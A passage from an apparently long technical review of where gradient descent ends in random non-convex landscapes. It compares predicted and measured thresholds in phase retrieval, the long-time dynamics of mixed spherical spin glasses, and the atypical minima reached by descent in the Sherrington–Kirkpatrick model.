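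In phase retrieval, the signal takes the place of v, and the label distribution determines how much the curvature along it differs from the curvature in other directions. Maillard and colleagues derive the condition for any overlap, extending a calculation by Bonnaire and colleagues for the equator. A marginal minimum at q = 0 has a way down towards the signal if

average of y∗²F/(1 + gF/α) < average of yℓ′.

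As before, F is the curvature weight, ℓ′ is the slope of the loss at a data point, and g solves the Marchenko–Pastur equation at zero curvature. Without the term gF/α, the condition would be that the loss curves downwards along the signal. The term can only reduce the left side, so the loss can curve downwards along a tilted direction even when it does not along the signal.

The spectrum of a marginal minimum starts at zero, so an eigenvalue that leaves the bulk on the lower side is immediately negative. If the spectrum started above zero, the eigenvalue would first have to cross the gap down to zero, and the minimum would remain stable for longer.

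### A different threshold for each energy

Maillard and colleagues apply this condition to the predicted labels of the highest, typical and lowest minima in the band. For a = 0.01 on the equator, the highest minima become unstable at a ratio of 2.76 and the lowest at 4.39. The typical minima become unstable between these two ratios, well below the 7.49 at which the Kac–Rice count vanishes.

If the working hypothesis is right, descent from a random start in very high dimension should begin to succeed at an intermediate ratio, where the lowest minima are still stable but descent does not reach them. (One sentence in an appendix to the paper gives the opposite order of thresholds for a = 1. That seems to be a slip, because the same appendix reports that a = 1 shows the same behaviour as a = 0.01.)

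The condition guarantees a way out of the minimum, but it could lead to another trap closer to the signal. This did not happen in the simulations from uncorrelated starts, where runs that made progress towards the signal went on to recover it completely.

### The first uses of the idea

Stefano Sarao Mannelli and colleagues first linked this instability to the success of gradient descent in 2019, in two papers on the spiked matrix-tensor model, *Passed & Spurious* and *Who Is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* The task is to recover a hidden vector from two noisy arrays, a matrix and a tensor. Each matrix entry is a product of two components of the vector plus noise of variance Δ₂, and each tensor entry is a product of p components, with p at least 3, plus noise of variance Δₚ.

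*Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* recounts that the 2019 work showed gradient descent can find the hidden vector with high probability even when exponentially many bad minima provably exist. Descent first approaches the threshold states, which are marginal minima at the threshold energy, and escapes them if their Hessian has gone through a BBP transition.

The loss in this model is Gaussian, so the transition can be worked out from the semicircle example. On the equator, the matrix reduces the curvature towards the hidden vector by 1/Δ₂ in the usual scaling. The tensor does not reduce it at all, because its pull grows as the p-th power of the overlap. The random part of the Hessian has a scale of √((p − 1)/Δₚ + 1/Δ₂), and s is the ratio of the reduction to this scale. The threshold states therefore become unstable when

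1/Δ₂ > √((p − 1)/Δₚ + 1/Δ₂).

For p = 3 and Δₚ = 4, Δ₂ must therefore be below about 0.73. Deeper minima in this model have a gap in their spectrum, so they remain stable at lower noise levels, but they do not trap a run that never reaches them.

*Complex Dynamics* looked for the same sequence in phase retrieval, using the loss without a denominator. In one run at d = 2,048 and α = 10, the loss fell quickly to a plateau near the threshold energy. At about step 1,210, an eigenvalue separated from the bulk, after which the run moved to the signal. For dimensions from 512 to 8,192, the paper also compared Hessians when the loss reached the threshold energy. Above a certain α, the lowest eigenvalue was clearly separate from the second-lowest, and its eigenvector pointed partly at the signal. The eigenvector's overlap with the signal varied most from run to run near this α, as physicists expect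 at a phase transition.

The paper already relied on a version of the working hypothesis, since it identified the traps with threshold states, which it described as the most numerous minima. Using the approximate label distribution from the replica method, it predicted that descent would start to succeed at α ≈ 13.8. A finite value was interesting because existing guarantees for gradient descent from a random start required the number of measurements per unknown to grow with the logarithm of the dimension.

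But in simulations with between 500 and 125,000 runs for each dimension, a large fraction of runs succeeded at much lower ratios, generally before α ≈ 7. The researchers said they did not understand the cause.

### A way down that exists only at the start

Bonnaire and colleagues found a likely cause by following the Hessian throughout descent. They mainly studied the loss with a = 1. At a random starting point, the Hessian has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points towards the signal whenever α exceeds 1.13. (Approximate message passing also has a threshold of 1.13, but this is a coincidence, because changing a moves only the Hessian threshold.) In the states that descent reaches on the equator, this eigenvalue exists only above α ≈ 6.55. Between 1.13 and 6.55, a run starts with a downhill direction towards the signal but loses it on the way to a minimum.

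In a direction unrelated to the signal, the data contribute the plain average of the curvature weights F to the curvature of the loss. In the signal direction, they contribute the average of F weighted by y∗². At a random start with a = 1, the plain average is 6.49 and the weighted average is 1.51, because data points with a large y∗ tend to have small or negative F. So the loss curves upwards much less towards the signal than in other directions, and after the correction for the sphere, which is equal in all directions, it curves downwards towards the signal.

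Descent then makes |y| similar to |y∗|. If they matched exactly, the weights would be 8y∗²/(1 + y∗²), which is largest where |y∗| is large. Their plain average would be 2.75 and their weighted average 5.25, so the signal direction would have more upward curvature than the others. The labels at a real trap lie between these two extremes. Descent fits the sizes of the measurements but with the wrong signs, and this removes the difference in curvature that could have led it to the signal.

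Whether a run can use the early direction depends on the dimension d. The run's overlap starts at about 1/√d and grows roughly as exp(ct)/√d, where c depends on the initial curvature. Reaching an overlap of 0.4 therefore takes a time proportional to log(0.4√d), which is only 2.7 times as long for d = 1,000,000 as for d = 512. In infinite dimension, the direction disappears before the overlap has grown at all, but at any dimension a computer can handle, the run may gain enough overlap to avoid the minima on the equator.

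Bonnaire and colleagues followed a run at d = 2,048 that succeeded in this way at α = 3.1, less than half of 6.55. Between d = 256 and d = 8,192, the ratio needed for success from a random start increased with log d. Many ordinary runs succeed without reaching an equatorial minimum, so their success is poor evidence about which minima trap descent. Judging by their success rate alone, the minima would seem to stop trapping descent at a much lower ratio than they do. The test therefore needs runs that start with the overlap pinned.

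Bonnaire and colleagues also exploited the early direction deliberately, by starting descent at the lowest eigenvector of the initial Hessian instead of at a random point. Descent then recovered the signal from α ≈ 2.14 upward. For α between 1.13 and 2.14, it gained some information about the signal but got stuck in minima that overlapped only partially with it.

They point out that this effect does not occur in the matrix-tensor model. This is probably because, in a Gaussian landscape, moving down along the equator shifts the whole bulk of eigenvalues without changing its width or the signal's contribution, so an eigenvalue that starts separate from the bulk stays separate.

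Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, examined the starting Hessian in an extension of phase retrieval where the learner can have more parameters than it needs. Adding parameters changes the α at which the initial direction appears. With very many extra parameters, it appears at the weak-recovery threshold, the lowest α at which any method can do better than a random guess.

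Extra parameters can also change the type of transition. In a continuous transition, the eigenvector's overlap with the signal grows from zero as α passes the threshold, while in a discontinuous one it jumps to a positive value. Annesi and colleagues found that in discontinuous cases, the start of descent can carry information about the signal at finite size even below the predicted transition, and they estimated a lower threshold below which it carries none. Their results concern only the start of descent and do not identify the traps, but they suggest that success rates could be even harder to interpret in larger networks, because the early direction may be informative over a wider range of α.

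### Predicted and measured thresholds

For a = 0.01 and d = 512, Maillard and colleagues held the overlap at zero, then released it and recorded the range of α in which 30% to 70% of runs succeeded. This range agrees very well with the predicted threshold for typical minima. They also cite an estimate of about 4.0 for the same loss that accounts for the finite dimension, from *The role of the time-dependent Hessian in high-dimensional optimization* (2025), the published version of *From Zero to Hero*.

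If the threshold is near 4.0, the highest minima are very unlikely to be the main traps, because they open at 2.76 and descent would have started to succeed much earlier. The case against the lowest minima is weaker. They open at 4.39, which is only about 10% above 4.0, and results for other values of a show that errors of this size are possible:

| Constant a | Instability at a random start | Instability calculated from pinned runs | Predicted instability of typical minima | Success after pinning |
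|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 4.65 | not stated | about 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 6.55 | 5.94 | about 5.5 |

The first, second and fourth columns of numbers come from Bonnaire and colleagues, and the predictions for typical minima come from Maillard and colleagues. At a = 0.1, success begins within about 3% of the ratio calculated from the labels of pinned runs, but the gap is 16% at a = 1. Bonnaire and colleagues suspected strong finite-size effects. Making the learning rate ten times smaller moved the success threshold only to about 5.65, and pinning for longer than 30,000 steps made no difference.

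In their own simulations at a = 1 and d = 512, Maillard and colleagues found the transition between 4.15 and 5.20, below the prediction of 5.94. They note that the success rate changes gradually there, so a range around 50% may not suitably define the threshold.

Runs just above the true threshold may also fail because they are too short. The overlap grows from about 1/√512 to order one during the free phase only if the curvature along the descending direction is about −0.15 or more negative. Such failures would make the measured threshold too high, so they cannot explain why descent at a = 1 succeeds earlier than predicted.

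Even a precise measurement would only roughly locate the minima that trap descent. For a = 0.01, the thresholds of the highest and lowest minima are 1.63 apart. An uncertainty of ±0.2 covers about a quarter of that interval, and the number of minima can still vary exponentially within that range. Minima with different label distributions can also have the same threshold. The agreement supports the claim that descent ends near the typical energy, but it cannot show that descent samples the minima there evenly. A loss whose highest and lowest minima have more widely separated thresholds would allow a better test.

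### Where the prediction fails

Maillard and colleagues also tried warm starts, in which the initial point already has an overlap q₀ with the signal. As q₀ increases, descent succeeds at smaller values of α, and the measured boundary moves further below the prediction for typical minima.

Part of the problem is that the starting overlap is the wrong one to compare. On the equator, symmetry makes the gradient towards the signal almost vanish, so a run that settles there while pinned is close to a true stationary point. A positive overlap has no such symmetry, so once the program releases the run, the run can slide towards the signal and get stuck somewhere else, as the failed runs tended to do when α was large enough.

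The researchers therefore redrew the boundary using the average final overlap of the failed runs instead of q₀. This moved the boundary to larger α, closer to the prediction, but a clear gap remained. The correction may be too small because it leaves out every run that reached an overlap where the minima were already unstable and then escaped. The successful runs may therefore have passed through higher overlaps than the failed ones. If minima at higher overlaps become unstable at lower α, including these runs would narrow the gap further.

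Maillard and colleagues give two likely explanations for the rest of the gap. One is the finite dimension, whose effects become harder to control at large overlaps. The other is that their count averages over all data sets and may not describe a typical one. They expect a count for typical data sets to lower the predicted threshold, which would narrow the gap. Neither effect has been quantified yet, so it is unclear whether together they are large enough to close it.

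A third possibility is that the minima that trap descent after a warm start are not typical. They would have to open earlier than typical minima, for instance because they have higher energy. At overlaps of 0.1 and 0.2, the measured energies closely follow the typical energy, which argues against a large difference in energy there. But the traps could still differ in some property that affects the curvature towards the signal without changing the energy much. At higher overlaps there is no comparison of energies, so the traps there could also have higher energy than typical minima.

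The labels of the failed runs could help decide between these explanations. Applying the BBP condition to the labels measured at each final overlap gives a threshold that does not depend on the Kac–Rice count. Bonnaire and colleagues did this on the equator. If the threshold after a warm start matched the predicted boundary, the traps would have the expected instability, and the early successes would probably be due to the finite dimension or to how runs move after release. If the threshold instead matched the measured boundary, and kept matching it as d increased, the predicted labels would be wrong. A count for ordinary data sets would then be needed to tell whether the averaging caused the error or descent was reaching atypical minima.

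## Where gradient descent ends in spherical spin glasses

The tests in phase retrieval compare simulations at finite d with predictions for infinite d. Spherical spin glasses avoid this mismatch because exact equations describe gradient descent on them in the limit of infinite d. They are random landscapes from the physics of glasses, with no data or signal.

### Models with one kind of interaction

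A state of a spherical spin glass is a list of d real numbers, called spins, whose squares add up to d, so every state is a point on a sphere. In the 3-spin model, the energy is a sum over all groups of three spins, where each term multiplies the three spins by an independent Gaussian number. A p-spin model uses groups of p spins. A model is pure if all its groups have the same size.

In this section, the overlap q is the cosine of the angle between two states. Across random landscapes, the energies of two states have covariance d·f(q), where f(q) = q³/2 for the 3-spin model. The landscape is Gaussian with mean zero, so f determines all its statistics.

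At a stationary point of the 3-spin model, the Hessian eigenvalues form a semicircle of radius 2√f″(1), about 3.46, centred on a number μ. The value of μ depends on how steeply the energy changes radially outward from the centre of the sphere. In a pure model, the energy determines that slope because, as Pacco explains, the energy is homogeneous. In the 3-spin model, doubling every spin multiplies the energy of any state by eight, and μ = −3e, where e is the energy per spin.

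The lower edge of the spectrum is therefore at −3e − 3.46, which is zero at the threshold energy, e = −1.1547. Above this energy, almost all stationary points are saddles with many descending directions. Below it, almost all are minima whose spectrum starts above zero. Marginal minima can exist only at the threshold.

Minima are also most numerous at the threshold energy. According to a formula in *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses* (Folena and Zamponi, 2023), the complexity rises from zero at the lowest energy, about −1.172, to 0.0132 at the threshold, which corresponds to about 10⁵⁷ minima for 10,000 spins. Above the threshold, the number of stationary points keeps growing, but they are saddles.

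In this model, the complexity of minima is still rising with energy, with a slope of about 0.58, at the threshold where the minima run out, so it has no smooth peak. Even if basin size varied with energy, descent would still end at the threshold unless the log basin volume per spin fell by more than 0.58 per unit increase in energy. The fact that descent ends at the threshold of a pure model is therefore weak evidence that basins are equal in size.

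### Exact equations for descent

Two functions describe descent in infinite dimension. The correlation C(t, t′) is the overlap between the states at times t and t′. The response R(t, t′) measures how much a small push at time t′ changes the state at the later time t. For a random start, the correlation obeys

∂C(t, t′)/∂t = −μ(t)C(t, t′) + ∫ f″(C(t, s))R(t, s)C(s, t′) ds + ∫ f′(C(t, s))R(t′, s) ds,

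where s runs from 0 to t in the first integral and from 0 to t′ in the second. The response obeys a similar equation. The term with μ(t) keeps the state on the sphere. The integrals carry the memory of the process: the landscape is fixed, so the slope at the current state is correlated with the slopes at earlier states that overlap with it. The same functions give the energy,

e(t) = −∫ f′(C(t, s))R(t, s) ds, with s running from 0 to t.

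Physicists call these the dynamical mean-field equations. Mathematicians have proved that they hold in the limit of infinite d at any fixed time. Because d goes to infinity before the time becomes long, descent gets ever closer to a final energy but never stops in a particular minimum, as it would if d were finite.

*Gradient descent dynamics in the mixed p-spin spherical model* (Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2020) compared the equations with direct simulations of 8,192 and 32,768 spins that interact in groups of two and three. The simulated energies closely matched the equations until the runs ended at time 900.

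In 1993, Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan found how the solution behaves at long times in pure models. Descent slows as the surrounding landscape flattens, and the older the system is, the longer it takes to move a given distance. Yet the system never stops moving, and its overlap with any earlier state eventually falls to zero, a behavior known as weak ergodicity breaking. The Hessian becomes marginal, which in a pure model leaves only one possible energy, −1.1547. Folena and Zamponi describe the system as also sampling this threshold level uniformly in the long run, which is a form of the Edwards hypothesis at fixed energy.

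The mathematician Mark Sellke published a proof of the final energy in 2024. It covers descent with a little random noise and shows that the long-time energy tends to the threshold as the noise tends to zero. Half of the proof shows that the dynamics keeps descending until it reaches energies where approximate minima exist, and a pure model has none above the threshold. The other half uses a limit on what any stable algorithm can reach, meaning an algorithm whose output changes only slightly when the random couplings change slightly. Gradient descent run for a bounded time is stable. The lowest energy such an algorithm can reach is the algorithmic bound,

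e_alg = −∫ √f″(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

For the 3-spin model this integral gives −1.1547 again, so descent can neither stop above the threshold nor pass below it.

### Mixed models and two meanings of "most numerous"

A mixed model adds interactions of two sizes, for example

f(q) = ½[λq^p + (1 − λ)q^s],

where λ is the weight of the smaller groups. The name "3+4" means p = 3 and s = 4. The two parts scale differently when all spins grow, so the energy no longer fixes μ. Two stationary points with the same energy can have spectra with different centres, and marginal minima exist over a whole range of energies.

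In *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*, Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2020) studied the 3+4 model, with f(q) = (q³ + q⁴)/2. According to their formula for the complexity at given e and μ, the model has marginal minima at all energies from about −1.716 to −1.644. These minima all have the same Hessian spectrum, a semicircle from 0 to 12. Comparing Hessian spectra in this model could therefore show that descent ended in a marginal minimum, but not which energy it reached.

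Setting the slope of that formula to zero locates the most numerous marginal minima at −1.680. These are also the most numerous minima of any kind. But saddles outnumber them at the same energy. Marginal minima are the commonest kind of stationary point only at a lower energy, −1.6905, where the formula for the threshold,

e_th = −[f(1)(f″(1) − f′(1)) + f′(1)²] / [f′(1)√f″(1)],

places the boundary between typical saddles and typical minima. In a pure model the two energies coincide.

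Cugliandolo and Kurchan's solution, extended to mixed models, ends at the threshold energy. If gradient descent follows this solution, it ends below the energy where minima are most numerous. In the 3+4 model, the two energies are −1.6905 and −1.680. They differ by only 0.01, but there are exp(0.0027d) times as many minima at the higher energy, or about 800 billion times as many for d = 10,000 spins. In the 3+9 model with λ = 0.781, the threshold is at −1.259 and the most numerous minima are at −1.114. The factor there is exp(0.085d), or about 10³⁷ for only 1,000 spins.

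This matters for the working hypothesis because Maillard and colleagues identify typical minima in phase retrieval by finding the energy at which minima are most numerous. The same method gives an energy of −1.114 in the 3+9 model. The threshold minima would be typical only in the sense that most minima at the same energy have the same spectrum. Folena and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that gradient descent in such models relaxes to the energy of the most numerous metastable states.

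The count is uncertain, partly because it averages over landscapes. Folena and Zamponi also warn that the standard complexity, which assumes a single level of grouping between replicas, is ill-defined and unstable above the threshold. A more elaborate calculation could lower the counts or move their peak, so the figure of −1.114 may change. The threshold formula also fails in some mixtures, where it gives an energy below the lowest point of the landscape.

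### Starting from a prepared state

A random start has an energy close to zero. In the 3+4 model, Folena and colleagues also tried lower-energy starts, drawn from thermal equilibrium at a chosen temperature. The coldest useful starts are near the mode-coupling temperature, 0.805 in this model, below which equilibrium motion freezes. The starting energy there is about −1.24. States with that energy occupy about exp(−0.77d) of the sphere, so a random start would never be one of them.

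When gradient descent started from high-temperature states, the energy approached −1.6905. When it started from states just above the mode-coupling temperature, the energy fell below the threshold energy, and the final states still overlapped with the starting ones. In the pure 3-spin model, gradient descent reached the same threshold energy from every starting temperature above freezing.

The prepared runs still approached marginal states. Most minima below the threshold have a spectrum that starts above zero, so these runs reached minima that are atypical for their energy. Folena and colleagues tried to identify them by counting only minima at a given overlap with the starting point. The minima that dominated this count had properties incompatible with those of the minima the dynamics reached, so including the final overlap in the count was not enough to correct the prediction.

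Their integration reached times of about 2,500, too short to prove that the overlap with the start would last. Reaching 10⁶ on a uniform time grid would take about a billion gigabytes of memory. In *Strong ergodicity breaking in dynamical mean-field equations for mixed p-spin glasses*, Citro and Ricci-Tersenghi (2025) reached 10⁶ by using a grid that is fine only where the functions change quickly. They started the 3+4 model at 1.001 times the mode-coupling temperature. The energy settled after a time of about 100, but the overlap with the start kept falling until about 10,000 and then levelled off at 0.658. This lasting memory of the start is called strong ergodicity breaking. Overlaps with later states levelled off at higher values, so the region that the system explored kept shrinking.

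Lang, Sachdev and Diehl (2025), in *Numerical renormalization of glassy dynamics*, used another method that also reaches times of 10⁶. They found that gradient descent loses memory of its starting point and ends at the threshold energy if it starts above a critical temperature, but keeps that memory and ends lower if it starts somewhat below it. In the 3+4 model, the critical temperature is 1.0377 times the mode-coupling temperature. Folena and colleagues had estimated a ratio of about 1.13 from an approximate solution. With equal weights, the ratio rises to 1.254 in the 3+9 model, so memory persists from hotter starts, relative to the mode-coupling temperature, when the two group sizes are further apart.

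A random start corresponds to infinite temperature. By these results, it should be on the side of the boundary where gradient descent forgets its starting point, and the lower energies come from choosing unusual starting points.

### The dispute about random starts

Folena and Zamponi had reached a different conclusion in 2023. They integrated the equations from random starts up to time 1,500, for mixtures from 2+3 to 2+9 and from 3+4 to 3+13. They also expanded the solution in powers of time, with more than 1,000 terms, to measure how quickly each quantity approached its limit, and then extrapolated to infinite time.

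In every mixture the spectrum approached marginality, but the extrapolated energy was above the threshold energy. The gap between the two energies was tiny when the two group sizes were close and grew with the difference between them. The overlap with the random start also seemed to level off above zero. Folena and Zamponi concluded that descent from a random start probably always stays correlated with that start, and that the final energy cannot be calculated from a simple description of the landscape.

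They had good reason to doubt the old solution in some mixtures. For the 2+9 model with λ = 0.857, the threshold formula predicts an energy of −1.225, which is below the algorithmic bound of −1.163, so descent cannot reach it. Their case was weaker where the old solution remained possible. They acknowledged that the dynamics might change qualitatively at times they could not reach, in which case a new solution with several slow time scales might restore forgetting.

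Kent-Dobias (2024), in *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems*, proposed another candidate for the final energy. Instead of counting stationary points, he studied the set of all states that have a given energy. He calculated the average of its Euler characteristic, a number that is large and negative when the set has many holes and large and positive when it consists of many separate pieces. The sign changes at what he calls the shattering energy,

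e_sh = −√[4f(1)(1 − f(1)/f′(1))].

In pure models, this energy equals the threshold energy. In mixed models it is higher, so gradient descent reaches it before the threshold. Kent-Dobias conjectured that descent from a random start ends at this energy. His predictions were close to Folena and Zamponi's 2023 extrapolations, and the remaining discrepancies were about as large as the differences between their two extrapolation methods. He called the evidence inconclusive.

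The conjecture is intuitive but may be wrong, because after the break into pieces the state can keep moving down within its own piece. The calculation also does not determine whether one large connected piece survives among many small ones. The conjecture cannot be settled using the 3+4 model with equal weights, because its shattering and threshold energies differ by only 0.0002.

### The 2026 solution

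In August 2026, Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Phase Diagram and Exact Asymptotic Energies of Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses*, solved the long-time equations for random starts in mixed models. Their main tool is a function X(C) that links response to correlation,

R(t, t′) = X(C(t, t′)) · ∂C(t, t′)/∂t′.

In thermal equilibrium, X is one over the temperature. Gradient descent has no real temperature, but 1/X plays a similar role and can differ between fast and slow parts of the motion. A constant X means all the slow motion shares one effective temperature, as in Cugliandolo and Kurchan's solution for pure models.

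The solution depends on three assumptions. First, the time scales are widely separated, and correlations across different scales combine by taking the smaller of the two. Second, the motion within each scale has reached a local equilibrium, so it has a single effective temperature. Third, when the equations have several stable solutions, descent follows the one with the highest energy because it reaches that one first on the way down. Lang and colleagues derive, rather than assume, that the system forgets its start. In all their solutions, the overlap with any fixed earlier state decays to zero.

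The final energy is then

e = −f′(1)/√f″(1) − ∫ f′(c)X(c) dc, with c running from 0 to 1.

If X is constant, marginality requires X = √f″(1)/f′(1) − 1/√f″(1), and the formula gives the classical threshold. For the pure 3-spin model, X is 0.577 and the two terms, −0.866 and −0.289, add up to −1.1547.

If X instead varies continuously over the whole range, the equations give X(c) = f‴(c)/(2f″(c)^(3/2)). This is the derivative of −1/√f″(c), so integrating by parts cancels the first term of the energy and leaves −∫√f″(c) dc. This energy equals the algorithmic bound, so no stable algorithm can do better than descent in this case.

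Which case applies depends on the mixture. In the 2+3 model, X is constant for every λ below 1, so descent ends at the classical threshold. For 2+s models with s above 3, there are three regimes:

- Up to λ = s/(3(s − 2)), descent ends at the classical threshold.
- Beyond that value, X is constant for high correlations and varies continuously for low ones. Descent ends above the classical threshold and above the algorithmic bound.
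- From λ = s²(s − 1)/[(s − 2)(s² + s + 6)] upwards, X varies continuously throughout and descent reaches the algorithmic bound.

For the 2+9 model, the boundaries are at λ = 0.429 and 0.964. The last regime therefore occurs only when pairwise interactions dominate the landscape, and these interactions on their own produce only two minima.

In the 3+s models, descent ends at the classical threshold for every λ if s is below 10. If s is above 10, some mixtures have two effective temperatures or a combination of constant and continuous parts, and the classical solution returns when λ is close to 1. In the 3+15 model, the classical solution fails between λ = 0.752 and 0.996. When the smaller groups have three or more spins, descent in a mixture always stays above the algorithmic bound. Lang and colleagues say this bound is proved for mixtures of even group sizes and conjectured for others.

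The table below gives the candidate energies, calculated from the formulas above with the same scaling of f, for the pure 3-spin model and two of the mixtures that Folena and Zamponi studied.

| Model | Classical threshold | Shattering energy | Final energy in the 2026 solution | Algorithmic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure 3-spin | −1.155 | −1.155 | −1.155 | −1.155 |
| 3+9, λ = 0.781 | −1.259 | −1.240 | −1.259 | −1.281 |
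| 2+9, λ = 0.857 | −1.225 | about −1.155 | −1.161 | −1.163 |

The shattering energy for 2+9 is approximate because the simple formula is unreliable there. Kent-Dobias used a more elaborate calculation for such mixtures.

If the solution is right, Folena and Zamponi's 2023 study was correct that descent ends above the classical threshold in the mixtures they chose from 2+4 to 2+9. In 2+3 and in the mixtures from 3+4 to 3+9, descent would end at the classical threshold, and the apparent gap would come from extrapolating a very slow process from times that were too short. The study's finding that descent keeps a lasting overlap with its random start would be an artefact of the same kind. Kent-Dobias's conjecture would also fail, most clearly in the 3+9 model, where his prediction is 0.02 too high.

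The solution has not been proved, and its selection rule in particular is a plausible guess about which of several mathematically possible outcomes descent follows. Lang and colleagues tested it by integrating the full equations for two mixtures, 3+15 with λ = 0.8 and 2+9 with λ = 0.9. The extrapolated energies agreed with the predictions, and the measured X moved slowly towards the predicted curves but was still some way off at low correlations. Neither test covers the mixtures from 3+4 to 3+9, where the new solution contradicts the 2023 extrapolations most directly. Lang, Sachdev and Diehl partly fill this gap, since they also found the classical threshold after hot starts at times up to 10⁶. A run of that length from a random start in the 3+9 model, with the λ used in 2023, would be a more decisive check.

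The dispute matters little for the working hypothesis, because in the 3+9 model the classical threshold, the shattering energy and the 2023 extrapolation are all much closer to one another than to −1.114, the energy at which the averaged count puts the most numerous minima. Unless a better count puts those minima at a very different energy, gradient descent in this model ends among much rarer ones. Both kinds are marginal, so the hypothesis would predict the Hessian spectrum correctly but the energy incorrectly.

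### Adding a signal

The spiked matrix-tensor model is a 2+p mixture with a signal added. It is the model in which researchers first linked the success of descent to the instability of threshold states. Without the signal, the p = 3 model has a 2+3 landscape, and the 2026 solution confirms that descent on it ends at the threshold energy. For p = 4, according to the same solution, descent ends at a different energy when the matrix noise Δ₂ is smaller than the tensor noise Δ₄.

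In the matrix-tensor model, the predicted noise level at which descent starts to succeed does not depend on the energy of the marginal minima that trap it. All marginal minima on the equator have the same spectrum, and the matrix reduces their curvature towards the signal by the same amount, so they all become unstable at the same noise level. Measuring that level can therefore show that the traps are marginal, but not what their energy is. Phase retrieval allows a stronger test, because there the point of instability does depend on energy.

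## A spin glass in which descent ends in atypical minima

The working hypothesis fails more thoroughly in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model than in the mixed spherical models. Descent again does not end at the energy where minima are most common, and the minima it reaches also look different from most others at the same energy.

### The model and its local fields

The model has N spins, each equal to +1 or −1. Each pair of spins has a coupling J, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/N. A pair's energy is lower when its spins are equal if J is positive, and when they are opposite if J is negative. No arrangement of the spins minimizes the energy of every pair at once.

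The local field of spin i is half the energy cost of flipping it,

λᵢ = Sᵢ Σⱼ JᵢⱼSⱼ.

A spin with a negative local field is unstable, because flipping it lowers the energy. Descent flips one unstable spin at a time until it reaches a minimum, an arrangement in which no single flip lowers the energy. The energy per spin is minus half the average local field, so a minimum at energy −0.7 has an average field of 1.4. At a random start the fields follow a bell curve centred on zero, so half the spins are unstable.

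### What a typical minimum looks like

A. J. Bray and M. A. Moore published a count of these minima in 1980. De Chirico and Leuzzi (2026), in *Quenched complexity of marginal states in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass*, give it in a compact form. At almost all minima of a given energy, the local fields follow a bell curve of standard deviation 1, centred on some value u, with everything below zero cut off. Let Φ(u) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below u. The density of spins just above zero field, which we can call the intercept, is then

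p₀ = exp(−u²/2) / [√(2π) Φ(u)],

and the energy and complexity are

e = −(u + p₀)/2 and Σ = log[2Φ(u)] − u²/2 + (u − p₀)²/4.

The complexity peaks at 0.199, where u and p₀ are both 0.506 and the energy is −0.506. The intercept is large because a minimum only requires each field to be positive, so fields can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Like the count in phase retrieval, this is an average over random landscapes. It gives the correct complexity for an ordinary landscape only above an energy of −0.672, where the intercept is 0.256. Schnabel and Janke (2018), in *Distribution of metastable states of Ising spin glasses*, checked the shape of the complexity curve by simulation. For 48 and 64 spins, the measured curve agreed well down to an energy of about −0.6, below which it began to deviate. With 96 and 128 spins, their search could no longer find the highest-energy minima.

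### The local-field test

Eastham, Blythe and colleagues (2006), in *Mechanism for the failure of the Edwards hypothesis*, ran descent 65 times on systems of 5,000 spins, flipping a randomly chosen unstable spin at each step. The final energies clustered tightly around −0.7. By the formulas above, the complexity there is about 0.10, half its maximum, so minima at −0.7 are at least 10²¹⁴ times rarer than those at −0.506. The complexity rises with energy at −0.7, with a slope of about 0.94. If descent ends there, the average basin must shrink as fast as the number of minima grows, which for 5,000 spins is a factor of about 10²⁰ for every 0.01 of extra energy.

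The team then compared the local fields of the final states with those of typical minima at −0.7. The formula gives an intercept of about 0.23 for typical minima. The minima that descent reached had an intercept of 0.06 with 1,000 spins and about 0.03 with 5,000 and 10,000. Their density of local fields rose roughly linearly from almost zero at zero field.

The claims about energy and about other properties both fail. The fixed-energy version of the Edwards hypothesis also fails, because it wrongly implies that nearly every run would end with an intercept near 0.23. Baule and colleagues describe a still weaker version, in which descent samples evenly only the minima it can reach. The local fields do not rule out this version, but it helps little if a theorist can count all the minima but cannot count the reachable ones separately.

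The 0.23 in this comparison is approximate, because −0.7 lies slightly below −0.672. The correction is zero at −0.672 and grows below it, but it would have to be very large to bring the intercept down to 0.03 by −0.7. The approximation becomes less reliable at lower energies. The exact intercept is zero at the ground state, the lowest energy.

The difference in intercept matters for what happens next. If two spins flip together, the energy changes by

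2λᵢ + 2λⱼ − 4JᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ,

which can be negative even when both fields are positive. With 5,000 spins, the couplings have a typical size of 0.014. A typical minimum at −0.7 has about 16 spins with fields smaller than that, which make 120 pairs, and by a rough estimate a third of these pairs could lower the energy by flipping together. A minimum that descent reaches has only two or three such spins. Descent avoids the fragile minima that make up the great majority, although it never tries to flip two spins at once.

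### Why descent stops so early

When spin i flips, the local field of every other spin j changes by −2JᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ. These changes sum to −2λᵢ, which is positive because only unstable spins flip. Each flip therefore makes the other spins slightly more stable on average.

Eastham and colleagues found that this gain varies between spins. They paused descent after 100 flips and again after 500, and calculated how flipping all the spins with fields between −1 and −0.5 would affect the others. The most unstable spins gained most, while very stable ones gained less or lost. This is because most of a very unstable spin's couplings are unsatisfied, so its coupling to a flipping spin probably is too, and the flip satisfies it. Most of a very stable spin's couplings are already satisfied, so the flip is more likely to make one unsatisfied.

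This bias ends the search quickly, before descent can move among the minima and settle in a common kind. One run with 5,000 spins, which always flipped the most unstable spin, stopped after 2,465 flips. Horner (2007), in *Time Dependent Local Field Distribution and Metastable States in the SK-Spin-Glass*, estimated that about a third of the spins never flip during descent with random choices, even in very large systems. The final state also keeps a small overlap with the starting state, about 0.07.

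### The drift-diffusion equation

To see whether such a bias could produce the observed distribution, Eastham and colleagues replaced the spins with a population of local fields. At each step one negative field changes sign, and all the others receive a small random push. If p(λ, t) is the density of fields, and one unit of time is N flips, then

∂p/∂t = [p(−λ)θ(λ) − p(λ)θ(−λ)]/q − c ∂p/∂λ + (σ²/2) ∂²p/∂λ².

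Here θ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and q is the share of spins that are still unstable. The first term moves flipped spins from −λ to +λ. The second makes the fields drift steadily towards stability at speed c. The third spreads the fields, because the pushes vary randomly with variance σ²/N, where σ² = 4 in the real model. Over N flips, the drift and the spreading both change the fields by an amount of order one, so neither is negligible.

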